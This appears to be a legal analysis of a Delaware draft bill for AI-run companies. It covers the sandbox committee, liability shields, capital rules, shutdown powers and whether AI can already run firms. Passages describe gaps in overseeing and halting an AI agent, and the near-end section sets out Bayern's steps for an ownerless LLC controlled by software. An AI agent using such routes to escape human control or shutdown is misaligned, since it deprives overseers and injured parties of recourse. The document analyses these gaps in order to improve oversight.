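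However, the drafters specified the member's duties but not the manager's, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. Even if general agency law did apply, the standard might differ from the one for company directors. According to a Widener Law blog post, an agent's duty of care under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, differs from a corporate fiduciary's. An agent generally must show ordinary skill for the job, whereas Delaware courts usually hold directors liable only for gross negligence.

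The case for reading in a duty of loyalty is probably stronger, because an AI agent can have something like a conflict of interest. Suppose the coffee company's agent comes from a developer that also sells accounting software, and the developer designed the agent to buy that software even when a rival product is cheaper. If the agent owed the company loyalty, a court might cancel the purchase or hold the developer liable for knowingly helping the agent breach that duty. Without that duty, the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on a claim such as fraud.

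## Who would supervise these companies, and could they be stopped?

An AIC's owner would have little obligation to monitor the AI agent day to day, so most outside control would have to come from the state. Under the draft bill, a new Sandbox Committee would decide which firms may form an AIC, and the secretary of state could order one to close without going to court. But officials would rely largely on the owner to tell them what the agent was doing, and entirely on the owner to switch it off.

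### The Sandbox Committee

The committee would have ten voting members. The secretary of state, the attorney general, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission would be members because of their offices. The governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience developing or implementing AI. The secretary of state would appoint another two, for whom the Delaware House of Representatives draft sets no qualifications. Four legislators, one from the majority and one from the minority in each house, would attend without a vote.

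The secretary would chair the committee, and any decision would need six votes, however many members attended. Seven of the ten votes would belong to the secretary and people she or the governor could dismiss at will. Those seven could admit an applicant even if the attorney general, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission all objected.

When the governor signed the resolution in July 2025, his office promised that the judiciary and the legislature would help oversee the sandbox, according to Delaware News. Both would have a role under the draft, but a legislator would have a vote only by chairing the AI Commission, which Krista Griffith now chairs.

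### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose the LLC that sells coffee machines applies to let an agent run its bean business. The LLC would have to describe the business, its benefits to the public, and its risks to trading partners and bystanders. It would also have to disclose any criminal convictions, civil judgments and regulatory investigations involving the firm or its key staff, list every law it wanted waived, and prove it had enough money.

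The application must include a test plan, with estimated dates for entering and leaving the market, and a plan for winding the test down. The wind-down plan has to cover what happens if the test runs its full course, if the owner ends it early and if the state shuts it down. For a state shutdown, the coffee company would also have to explain how it would fulfil outstanding orders or pass them to somebody else.

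The owner must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent. The draft doesn't require a demonstration of that ability or a test of the agent before it starts work, but the committee could make either a condition of approval.

The secretary of state, acting as Sandbox Administrator, would have ten business days to check the application, consult the affected agencies and recommend a decision. The committee would have to decide within 30 calendar days of filing. It could extend the deadline once by up to 30 days, or by up to 60 days if the applicant agreed. Ten business days is very little time to assess software that would run an entire business, particularly if several applications arrived together.

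Each agency would have a veto over exemptions from the rules it administers. If the coffee company asked to skip a food safety permit, the agency that issues the permit could block the exemption. An agency that didn't reply would seemingly block it too, because the veto applies whenever the agency "does not approve". However, the veto covers only the exemption, so the committee could still admit the coffee company on condition that it got the permit.

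To approve an application, the committee must find that the applicant understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and end it, and to protect counterparties if the test fails. The applicant must also describe the public benefit and the risk to bystanders, but the committee doesn't have to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

### Three time limits

The 24-month test period starts when the AIC receives its registration number, the sandbox's 30-month period starts when the sandbox opens, and the law's 36-month period starts when the law is enacted.

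Suppose the governor signed the bill on July 1, 2027, and the sandbox opened on January 1, 2028. The sandbox and the law would end on July 1, 2030. An AIC registered in March 2028 could have its full 24 months, but one registered in January 2029 would have only about 18.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the program's end would leave the legislature "a full record for deciding how to legislate", but the dates make this doubtful. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, so in this example it could be due at the end of 2030. Delaware's regular legislative session finishes on June 30, so legislators would have to renew the law or let it lapse before they saw the report. The law requiring the report would also have expired by the time the report was due. The committee may publish interim reports, but it doesn't have to.

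The draft also has no rules for an AIC that still has debts or unfinished contracts when the law expires. An owner that gives at least 30 days' notice before its test ends has up to 60 days afterwards to stop offering the service, and it must keep fulfilling any continuing duties or find someone else to do so. If a test ended on June 30, 2030, those 60 days would run until late August, after the statute that created the company had lapsed.

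### What an AIC would have to disclose, and to whom

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to give its owner's name and contact details and its registration number, and say that the company chapter limits liability for the transaction. It would have to explain that the state doesn't endorse the business and that the test is temporary, and say when the test should end. It would also have to tell the counterparty where to complain and that any dispute over the transaction would go to the Court of Chancery.

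These warnings are useful, but they omit much of what a cautious supplier would want to know. An AIC wouldn't have to disclose which laws the committee had waived, how much money it held or what its agent could do. A roaster selling beans to the coffee company on credit would have to request that information or do without it. The committee could require more disclosures.

Counterparties can't be individuals, so on a literal reading the coffee company could sell beans to an office that trades as an LLC, but not to a family or a self-employed plumber who has never set up a company.

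Other clauses don't fit this reading well. Participants remain subject to Delaware's consumer protection laws, and an AIC must tell counterparties that they can take consumer protection matters to the attorney general. These clauses may only be a precaution in case an AIC breaks the rule and sells to individuals. Or the drafters may have meant to allow consumer sales and worded the definition carelessly. A test limited to businesses would be much less risky than one open to the public, so the next version should make the rule explicit.

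### Could the state stop an AIC?

The secretary of state could immediately suspend or revoke an owner's participation and order the AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had done, was doing or was about to do something that:

- violated the sandbox chapter or the company chapter
- was an unfair or deceptive trade practice
- broke state or federal criminal law
- was contrary to public policy or harmful to the state or its residents
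- fell outside the AIC's authorized purpose
- fell outside the approved application

Harm to "the interests of this State or its residents" could cover almost anything, so the secretary would rarely lack a reason to act. The draft lets her order an AIC's dissolution herself. Officials could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve one, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote, but their description understates her power.

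One weakness is that the grounds refer to what the owner does and don't mention the agent. If the agent sent false invoices without the owner's knowledge, the owner could argue that it had done nothing wrong itself. That argument would probably fail, because several of the grounds make little sense unless they cover the AIC's own activities, but adding a few words to the grounds would rule it out.

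Speed is a more serious problem. Chandrasekaran, the University of Delaware computer scientist, told Spotlight Delaware that agents in her research can produce about 10,000 pieces of code in a few minutes, a job that might take her a couple of years. The draft sets no timetable for an owner's reports and leaves it to the committee to require periodic ones by rule. If the committee chose monthly reports, an agent making one payment a minute would make about 43,000 payments between reports.

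The secretary could also learn of problems sooner. The owner must promptly report an adverse event, counterparties can complain, and the secretary can demand any record of the test, including everything the agent receives or produces. But an owner can report only what it has noticed, and someone in the secretary's office would have to know which records to ask for. The draft doesn't require automatic alerts or a live feed of the agent's transactions.

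Even an immediate order would take time to have an effect, because the secretary could not shut off the agent herself. She would have to contact the owner, whose staff would cut the agent off, probably by cancelling its access to the company's bank account, email and other tools. If the staff were asleep or the owner refused, the agent could go on trading. The draft gives the secretary no power to freeze the AIC's bank account, so she would probably need help from a court.

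An order also would not reverse what the agent had already done. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, told Spotlight Delaware that an agent might delete a whole database or disclose data to the wrong people. Either could happen before anyone wrote a complaint.

The power to close an AIC would work best against harm that builds up over days or weeks, such as a run of misleading invoices. A sudden error calls for controls that work as fast as the agent, such as a cap on hourly payments or a program that halts it when its behaviour changes. The committee could require such controls before approving an application, but it wouldn't have to. The draft therefore leaves the most useful safeguards optional, which is a strong point in Suleyman's favour if his objection is about control.

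### Secrecy and appeals

The draft would exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act anything regulators obtain from an applicant or participant, including the periodic reports. Quinn noted that the exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. If regulators passed a complaint or the results of an investigation to another agency, the information would remain confidential, and the owner could publish it only if required by law.

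Committee members would also have to keep these records confidential. The four legislators on the committee could read an incident report but couldn't tell their colleagues what was in it, even when those colleagues were deciding whether to renew the law.

There is a reasonable case for keeping applicants' business plans and details of their software and security secret, since fewer would apply if competitors could read them. But Delaware's open records law already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The new exemption would matter most for other records, such as accident reports, which the public has good reason to see.

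Regulators could still share confidential records with other state agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators, and with the State Auditor for an audit. The committee's reports could include test results. The exemption also doesn't clearly cover documents the committee writes, such as the order listing the laws it has waived for an AIC, although nobody would have to publish them. The legislature may also debate open records more widely. Baker (2026), in *Top Delaware Senate Democrat calls for reforms to state's transparency law*, reports that a leading Democrat in the state Senate wants broad reform of the state's transparency law.

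The draft also exempts the sandbox's rules and decisions from Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which ordinarily requires agencies to give public notice of proposed rules and lets people challenge decisions in court. The secretary could adopt emergency rules on her own, but they would expire after 60 days unless the committee adopted them.

The drafters presumably wanted to save time, since a 30-month program has little time for making rules. Removing appeals is fairly harmless when the committee rejects an application, because the applicant is left where it started. It is harder to justify once an AIC is trading and has staff and open contracts. The owner could appeal a suspension only to the committee, which the secretary chairs, and the committee's decision would be final. A competitor that thought the committee had waived a law unfairly couldn't appeal either.

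Some court review would probably survive. Delaware judges can use a procedure called certiorari to examine certain decisions that carry no right of appeal, and the US Constitution limits a state's power to take property without a hearing. But in a certiorari case, the court checks only for legal errors in the record, not whether the decision was wise.

### The secretary of state and the Chief Justice

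The secretary of state would recommend whether to admit an applicant, chair the committee that decided, supervise the AIC, and chair the committee again if the owner appealed against her order. She is also one of the plan's main advocates and argued for it in a *Fortune* article with Nay. According to Spotlight Delaware, she told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

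An official who wants a program to become permanent may be slow to admit that a test has gone wrong. The draft does not require her or her two appointees to step aside when someone appeals her decision, although Delaware's general ethics law might sometimes require it.

There are good reasons to involve her office. It already registers Delaware's companies, and a scandal could damage the reputation that attracts them, so her interest in revenue also gives her a reason to be cautious. The legislature told the AI Commission to work with her on the framework. That supports giving her a part in designing the sandbox, but it is hardly a reason for her to hear appeals against her own decisions. Another member could chair the appeals.

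The Chief Justice's seat creates a different conflict. Disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to the Court of Chancery and from there to the Supreme Court, so the Chief Justice might have to judge a case about a company they had voted to admit. A judge in that position would normally withdraw, and Delaware can bring in a replacement from another court. The draft also lets the Chief Justice send a designee, who could still share confidential records with the Chief Justice.

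The drafters probably wanted the judiciary's knowledge of company law. They already had some, since the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Subcommittees* page lists Travis Laster, a vice chancellor of the Court of Chancery, as a member of the sandbox subcommittee. Advising on a law is easier to reconcile with a judge's job than voting on which companies may use it, so giving the judiciary a non-voting seat would keep the expertise and remove most of the conflict.

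### How Utah supervises its AI sandbox

Utah already runs an AI sandbox, with firmer duties for the regulator and more openness than Delaware's draft provides. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, a state office signs an agreement with the company and the head of the agency whose rule is the obstacle. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. The office must audit the company regularly, report to a legislative committee every year, and make its rules under the state's ordinary rulemaking law. Delaware's draft would allow audits but not require them, and it doesn't require an annual report.

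According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office publishes its agreements with companies, and people can request unpublished material under the state's records law. Companies in its prescription pilots report monthly on measures listed in their agreements. The agreements don't shield companies from liability, whereas Zeberkiewicz has described a liability shield as the incentive to join Delaware's sandbox.

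Utah also tends to grant autonomy in stages. In its prescription pilots, AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and at first a licensed physician reviews every refill. Doctronic, one of the companies, can stop these individual reviews for a group of medicines only after it has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change. Staged autonomy is easier to arrange for a narrow task than for a whole business, but Delaware's committee could try something similar, as long as the agent kept enough independence to meet the draft's definition.

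Utah's regulators have still faced criticism. In a letter on April 20, 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since met with the board and removed two drugs from Doctronic's approved list.

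Utah's medical board could only recommend a suspension. In Delaware, a board that administered the relevant rule could have refused the exemption at the start. But once a test was running there, outside experts would have far less information to challenge it with, because the company's reports to the state would be confidential.

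## Who would pay if an AI-run company caused harm?

The company would pay first, with whatever money it had. The draft bill leaves it unclear whether the owner would have to cover the rest. One part protects the owner much as company law protects any other owner, but another part seems to make the owner replace the company's lost money, and lets creditors enforce that duty.

### When the owner is protected

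Section 81-303 of the Delaware House of Representatives draft begins with the ordinary rule that a company's debts belong to the company. The member isn't liable for them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member", even after the company dissolves.

The draft then adds a protection that ordinary company statutes don't spell out. Courts sometimes make an owner pay because the company was merely its instrument, or because the company was acting as its agent, much as an employer pays for harm an employee causes at work. Either argument would come easily to someone suing the member of an AIC, which chooses the software and can retrain it at any time. The draft rules out both if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, meaning that it:

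1. could continue as a going concern
2. had sufficient capital for its line of business
3. could pay its debts as they came due
4. had total assets greater than its total liabilities, including possible ones such as a pending lawsuit, plus a minimum amount of capital
5. had cash, or securities that are almost as good as cash, at least equal to that minimum

The secretary of state would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure or formula, and it doesn't specify whether a company that operates cranes would need more than one that sells coffee. The test of sufficient capital may matter more in court, where a claimant could argue that if a company's money couldn't cover a foreseeable accident, it was never sufficient for the business.

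In *Fortune*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the member loses its protection if it "fails to capitalize the company". But under the proposal's text, a capital shortfall seems only to allow a claimant to argue that the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The claimant would still have to win one of those arguments.

Even an adequately capitalized AIC would not protect a member that used it to commit fraud or willfully violate the law. The draft counts a violation as willful if the violator "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, although "willful" normally excludes carelessness. The member would also be liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. If the coffee company's agent began selling printer paper, for example, the owner might have to pay for any resulting harm.

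The owner could hardly claim ignorance, because it can see every record the company keeps. The Innovation Attorney says the log of the agent's actions might itself remove the owner's protection.

### What the AI is presumed to know and intend

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. Fraud, for instance, normally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. When an AI agent does such a thing, courts need some way to decide whose knowledge counts.

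Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the buyers' side argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, which made sense because the program followed fixed rules. The developer of a language model can't foresee its individual decisions in the same way.

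The Delaware draft instead presumes that the agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can work out. Suppose the coffee company's agent buys ground coffee that contains hazelnut and sells it to offices as plain coffee, and several office workers with nut allergies become seriously ill. The agent and the company would be presumed to know about the hazelnut even if the agent had never seen an ingredient list, as long as the invoice called the product "noisette", because a language model can work out that this is French for hazelnut. A human buyer who spoke no French could honestly say that he hadn't known.

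A model trained on much of the internet can derive a great many facts, including many it would derive only if asked. Since the draft says "presumed", the company could try to prove that its agent didn't know a fact. But it is hard to see what would count as proof when the agent is presumed to know any fact it can derive.

The draft's rule on intent is equally demanding. It presumes that an agent intended any result a prudent person would have foreseen. In law, people usually intend a result if they want it or are practically certain it will happen. Merely failing to foresee what a prudent person would have foreseen is negligence, so the draft turns the test for negligence into a test for intent.

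That could expose the company to punitive damages, which courts reserve for the worst conduct. The presumption could also hurt the office workers it is supposed to help, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended, and an insurer might cite the presumption to refuse to pay them.

These presumptions apply to the agent and the company, not to the member, but they could still affect the member through the exception for willful violations. If the mislabelled coffee broke a food law, the agent's presumed knowledge would probably make the violation willful. The member would then be liable if it "used the AIC to engage in" the violation. That phrase could mean that the member set out to break the law, or only that the member ran a business through the AIC and the business broke the law. The broader reading would leave the member little protection against any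 foreseeable violation, but the narrower one is more natural.

### A worked example

These figures are invented, because the draft leaves the minimum capital to the secretary of state. Suppose she sets it at $250,000. Before the company ships the hazelnut coffee, it has $500,000 in cash and owes its suppliers $100,000. Its assets exceed the $350,000 it needs (its debts plus the minimum), it has enough cash, and we can assume it passes the other three tests. It then owes $3 million for the injuries, which brings its total debts to $3.1 million.

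If the owner doesn't have to add any money, the creditors share $500,000, or about 16 cents on the dollar. The injured workers get roughly $484,000 between them and the suppliers about $16,000. The owner loses only its investment.

But section 81-402(b) requires the member to make additional contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the company for them and lets a creditor enforce the duty on the company's behalf. To be adequately capitalized again, the company would need more than $3.35 million, the sum of its new debts and the minimum. It has $500,000, so the member would owe it more than $2.85 million.

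| | Owner need not add money | Owner must restore the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against the company | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Company's own cash | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Owner adds | Nothing | Just over $2.85 million |
| Creditors receive | About 16 cents on the dollar | Full payment |
| Left in the company | Nothing | Just over $250,000 |

The owner could then close the company and take back what was left. The owner's net payment would be $2.6 million, the same as it would have paid without limited liability.

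This is an interpretation of the text, and no lawyer seems to have published an analysis of it. The wording supports it fairly well, because the duty to add capital is mandatory and has no upper limit, and a creditor's right to enforce that duty would be nearly useless if it disappeared after a serious loss.

The rest of the draft suggests otherwise. Under section 81-303, the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The protection for the owner of an adequately capitalized company would achieve little if the owner had to pay anyway. Once the company dissolves, the owner is also liable for remaining claims only up to the amount it has received from the company since then. Zeberkiewicz, who compares the AIC to any other limited liability company, presumably didn't mean to write a statute that makes the owner pay for everything.

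A court might compromise by holding that the owner must cover ordinary trading losses but not damages, or that the duty ends when the owner dissolves the company, which the owner can do at any time. The drafters could settle this in one sentence, perhaps by capping the additional contributions at the minimum capital amount. As the draft stands, the coffee company's owner can't tell whether it is risking $500,000 or several million.

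Creditors could also collect under the duty only as much as the owner had. During the test, the owner has to be a Delaware entity, so a wealthy group could set up a new LLC to be the owner. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized, but only when it applies. If the LLC had $200,000 left at the time of the accident, creditors could collect that. To collect more from the group, they would need grounds to pierce the LLC's veil as well.

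Payments to the owner could shrink the pool further. The day before the accident, the company could have paid its owner almost $150,000 and still met the tests, leaving creditors about 11 cents on the dollar if nobody had to replace the money. The owner would have to return a payment only if it was unlawful and the owner had known at the time that it broke the rule.

### How an ordinary Delaware LLC compares

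An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital. Someone could open the same coffee business with $100 and would owe the company only any further contributions they had promised. So on paper, an AIC gives creditors more than an LLC does.

To collect from the owner of an LLC, a creditor usually has to persuade the Court of Chancery to pierce the veil. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela* (2021), the court listed the factors it considers: whether the company had adequate capital for the undertaking, was solvent, and observed corporate formalities, and whether the dominant owner siphoned off its funds or used it simply as a facade. The creditor must also show that the owner used the company fraudulently or unjustly. An unpaid debt alone isn't enough, and creditors seldom succeed.

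Adequate capital is just one of those factors for an LLC. For an AIC, unless one of the exceptions applied, it would defeat the argument that the company was the owner's instrument, even if the owner dominated it completely. So the draft requires more of the owner financially but provides more certainty in return.

The larger difference is that an ordinary company has a human manager. If a human buyer had knowingly sold the hazelnut coffee as plain, the injured workers could have sued him as well as the company, and he might have gone to prison. The AI agent can't be imprisoned, and it has no money, so the workers have one fewer defendant.

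This also matters for preventing harm, since people who manage companies are careful partly because they fear being sued, fired or prosecuted. Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents. If he is right, the law would have to put pressure on the owner instead, but section 81-303 protects the owner.

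### Why limited assets can lead to carelessness

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell published an article on what he called the judgment-proof problem. A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care or buy insurance, and too much reason to do risky things, because other people bear part of the loss.

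Suppose the coffee company has a 2% chance each year of causing its $3 million accident, and a $40,000 label-checking program would prevent it. The expected harm is $60,000 a year, so the program is worth buying. But an owner with full protection can lose only its $400,000 stake, which is the company's cash minus its debts. Its expected loss is $8,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the program. The program would pay for itself only if the owner had at least about $2 million at stake. If the owner had to restore the company's capital after the accident, its expected loss would be the full $60,000, and it would buy the program.

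A good minimum capital rule would therefore depend on how much damage a business could do. A flat amount would leave dangerous businesses with too little at stake and might keep harmless ones out.

Some legal scholars are more hopeful about liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The paper argues that AIs would need an A-corp's resources to achieve their goals, so these companies would respond rationally to the threat of paying damages. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three scholars call identifying the responsible AI the fundamental governance challenge of the AI economy.

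A registered company would help identify who is responsible, but it can't lose more than it has. If it had $500,000, its agent would have no financial reason to prefer a $3 million accident to a $30 million one. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that the law requires both a way to identify who is responsible and, where the risks are significant, a way to ensure that there is money to pay.

### People who never dealt with the company

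A roaster that sells beans to the coffee company can protect itself by asking for cash in advance, charging more for credit or making the owner guarantee the bill. The office workers can't do any of this. Their employer bought the coffee and received the disclosures about limited liability, but the workers may never have heard of the company before they fell ill.

Ordinary company law has the same gap. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed closing it by making shareholders pay a proportionate share of damages for injuries, while keeping limited liability for contracts. Legislatures have not adopted the idea, which would be simpler to apply to an AIC, with its one owner, than to a corporation with a million shareholders.

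The draft requires an AIC to tell its counterparties that the liability protections apply "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation". Someone hurt outside any transaction could argue that the owner is not protected from their claim. However, this wording appears only in the list of disclosures, and section 81-303 contains no such limit.

People whose injuries appear late would be worse off. A dissolved AIC can publish one notice in a Delaware newspaper, and anyone who hasn't sued within three years of the notice loses the right to sue, even if they weren't hurt until later. The Court of Chancery can order the company to set money aside for future claims and appoint someone to represent the unknown victims, but only if the company asks.

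Insurance could cover many of these losses, but the draft provides only that an AIC "may" buy it. Delaware requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and federal rules require most interstate trucking companies to have at least $750,000 of coverage. The Sandbox Committee could make insurance and other safeguards conditions of approval.

Some AICs would buy liability insurance because their customers required it. Businesses already require it of one another, as Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who now promotes the AIC, point out in a 2023 article reproduced in Jotup's *Series LLC*. A policy that a large customer required might also compensate an injured stranger. But an AIC whose customers had little bargaining power might go without insurance.

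In later work, Shavell found that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. Insurers also have little experience of companies with AI managers, and some may decline to cover them. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as a new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers against personal liability. An AIC has no directors or officers, and its manager has no assets to protect. Still, an insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a strong reason to inspect the agent before it started work, which the draft doesn't require anyone else to do.

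### Suing the owner or the developer

The draft protects the member from liability for the company's conduct, but under Section 81-302(c), other law can still hold members liable for their own conduct. The injured workers could therefore argue that the owner was careless in choosing or training the agent, or in ignoring earlier complaints about labels.

That could substantially weaken the owner's protection from liability. An owner that only invests in a company may have little to do with an accident, but the member of an AIC must choose the software that makes the decisions. A claimant could trace many harmful decisions back to that choice, but would still have to prove that the owner was careless and that this caused the harm.

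Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. An owner that told the jury its agent had gone rogue might persuade them that the owner should have had better controls.

If the owner had to pay, it might try to recover the money from the AIC. The draft requires an AIC to reimburse its member for liabilities and costs that result from being the member, unless they arise from a breach of the member's fiduciary duties or an unlawful payout. The coffee company's owner could spend $200,000 on legal fees and then claim a share of the same $500,000 as the injured workers. The draft puts the owner behind other creditors only for unpaid distributions, not for reimbursement.

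The draft doesn't mention the developer of the AI agent, so ordinary law would apply. An injured person might argue that the agent was a defective product or that the developer was negligent. In most states, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless, but Delaware doesn't apply that rule to sales of goods. A claimant there would generally have to prove negligence or a broken warranty.

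American courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, without deciding whether the company was liable. Such a claim might be harder to win for a supplier that had lost only money, since courts often limit compensation for financial losses to what the parties' contracts allow.

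The coffee company could sue the developer under its own contract, and any damages would go into the pool for creditors. But the owner decides whether the company sues, and the owner of an insolvent company would have little reason to fund a lawsuit if creditors would get all the proceeds, especially if the owner was also the developer. A receiver or bankruptcy trustee might have to sue instead.

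### Is the shield too generous?

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the proposed shield looks too generous and that its supporters haven't justified it well enough. TechSpot reported his criticism in October 2026, two days after Comer opened an inquiry that raised a similar concern.

By contrast, Ann Lipton, another law professor, questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Jenkins himself objects to the aim, and asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

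Either professor could be right, depending on how a court read the duty to restore capital. If the duty didn't survive a large loss, Baker would have a good case, because the owner could keep years of profits from a software-run business and leave injured strangers with 16 cents on the dollar. If the duty did survive, Lipton's doubt would be well founded, and a sensible owner would probably choose an ordinary LLC unless it badly needed a regulatory exemption.

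Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that an AIC would give injured people "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They add that the draft ties capital to liability. Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

Callahan is right that it can be hard to find out who is behind an agent, but when the business is known, courts can often already hold it responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The coffee machine company would also risk its own assets if it used an agent directly, but it might protect most of them from claims by forming an AIC.

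A company could already do much the same with a subsidiary LLC, which would need no minimum capital. This is the supporters' best answer to Baker, but it depends on a minimum capital requirement that nobody has set.

They also say the shield is available only to "participants that follow the rules", but the draft would still protect some owners who break them. If an owner failed to report an accident, the secretary of state could close its AIC, but section 81-303 would not remove the owner's protection for that failure alone. The next version could make the protection depend on prompt reporting and enough insurance to cover the injuries the business might foreseeably cause.

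## Can an AI already run a company under existing law?

An AI agent can already make almost all of a company's decisions, but under Delaware law it can't be a manager or director. Rejecting the draft bill would preserve that restriction, but people could still let software run a business. Some legal scholars argue that existing law even lets a person create a company that software controls and nobody owns.

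### Advice, approval and office

People use "AI-run company" for three different arrangements. Suppose the LLC that sells coffee machines supplies the beans through an ordinary subsidiary LLC managed by an employee. She could ask an AI agent which roaster to use, read its reasons and decide for herself. She could instead give the agent access to the company's email and bank account and approve whatever it does without reviewing it. Or the owner could try to replace her and name the agent itself as manager.

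| | Delaware corporation | Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take an AI's advice and decide for themselves | Lawful | Lawful | Not enough, because an AI agent must manage |
| People approve whatever an AI decides | Risky for the directors | Lawful if the owners agree to it | Unnecessary |
| An AI holds the office of manager or director | Not allowed | Not allowed | Required |

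The agent's orders could bind the company even if the employee never saw them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Delaware and nearly every other state have adopted, computer programs can form a contract without a person reviewing the terms.

Approving everything unread is most dangerous for corporate directors, who must inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors were grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Corporations can now excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowingly neglecting their duties. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, but the statute describes the expert as a "person", so it may not cover advice from software.

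Directors who will follow orders are nonetheless easy to hire. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), a law review article by law professor Lynn LoPucki, describes a trade in nominee directors, who do what a client tells them and resign on request. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. LoPucki points out that an algorithm could give the instructions as easily as a human client.

An LLC offers more freedom because its agreement can remove all of the manager's fiduciary duties, leaving only a basic duty of good faith and fair dealing. The coffee company's owner could agree to let the employee approve everything unread, with no other owners to object. She would still be liable for her own wrongs.

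### Who can be a manager or director in Delaware?

The Delaware LLC Act requires a manager to be a "person", and its definition covers individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts and other entities. Software doesn't seem to be any of these. Even LoPucki, who fears that algorithms will take control of companies, says they are legally property. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes a similar limit in agency law, where only a person can act as an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has yet received legal personhood.

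So if the coffee company's agreement named an AI agent as manager, the appointment would probably have no effect. An LLC's members manage it by default, so the owner might still be legally in charge of decisions it thought it had handed over. The AIC bill widens the meaning of "person" to cover an AI manager, which suggests that its drafters read the law the same way.

The rule for corporations is stricter. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so another company cannot serve. LoPucki argues that a corporation can avoid this rule by having no board, because section 141(a) allows its certificate of incorporation to provide for a different form of management. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate put BA 230 LLC in charge instead of a board. Delaware accepted the certificate and later an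 annual report that named no director, and it still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

LoPucki's experiment is limited evidence, because an official who accepts a filing doesn't decide whether a court would uphold it. He also gave the board's powers to an LLC, which is a legal person, rather than to software. An algorithm would still have to gain control of the LLC, so whether an AI can already run a company depends on LLC law.

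### Bayern's company without an owner

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way for software to gain that control in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC's operating agreement can settle almost everything about how the company acts, and agreements can refer to facts that the signers don't control. A loan contract, for example, can tie the interest rate to a figure a central bank publishes. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern argues that an operating agreement can likewise give legal effect to whatever an algorithm produces.

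The technique has four steps, which he sets out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC takes whatever actions the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property rights that would restrict it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC without a member.

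The software would still have no rights of its own. But the LLC could own property, make contracts and sue, and the software would decide when the LLC did so. Bayern calls the result a very close substitute for legal personhood.

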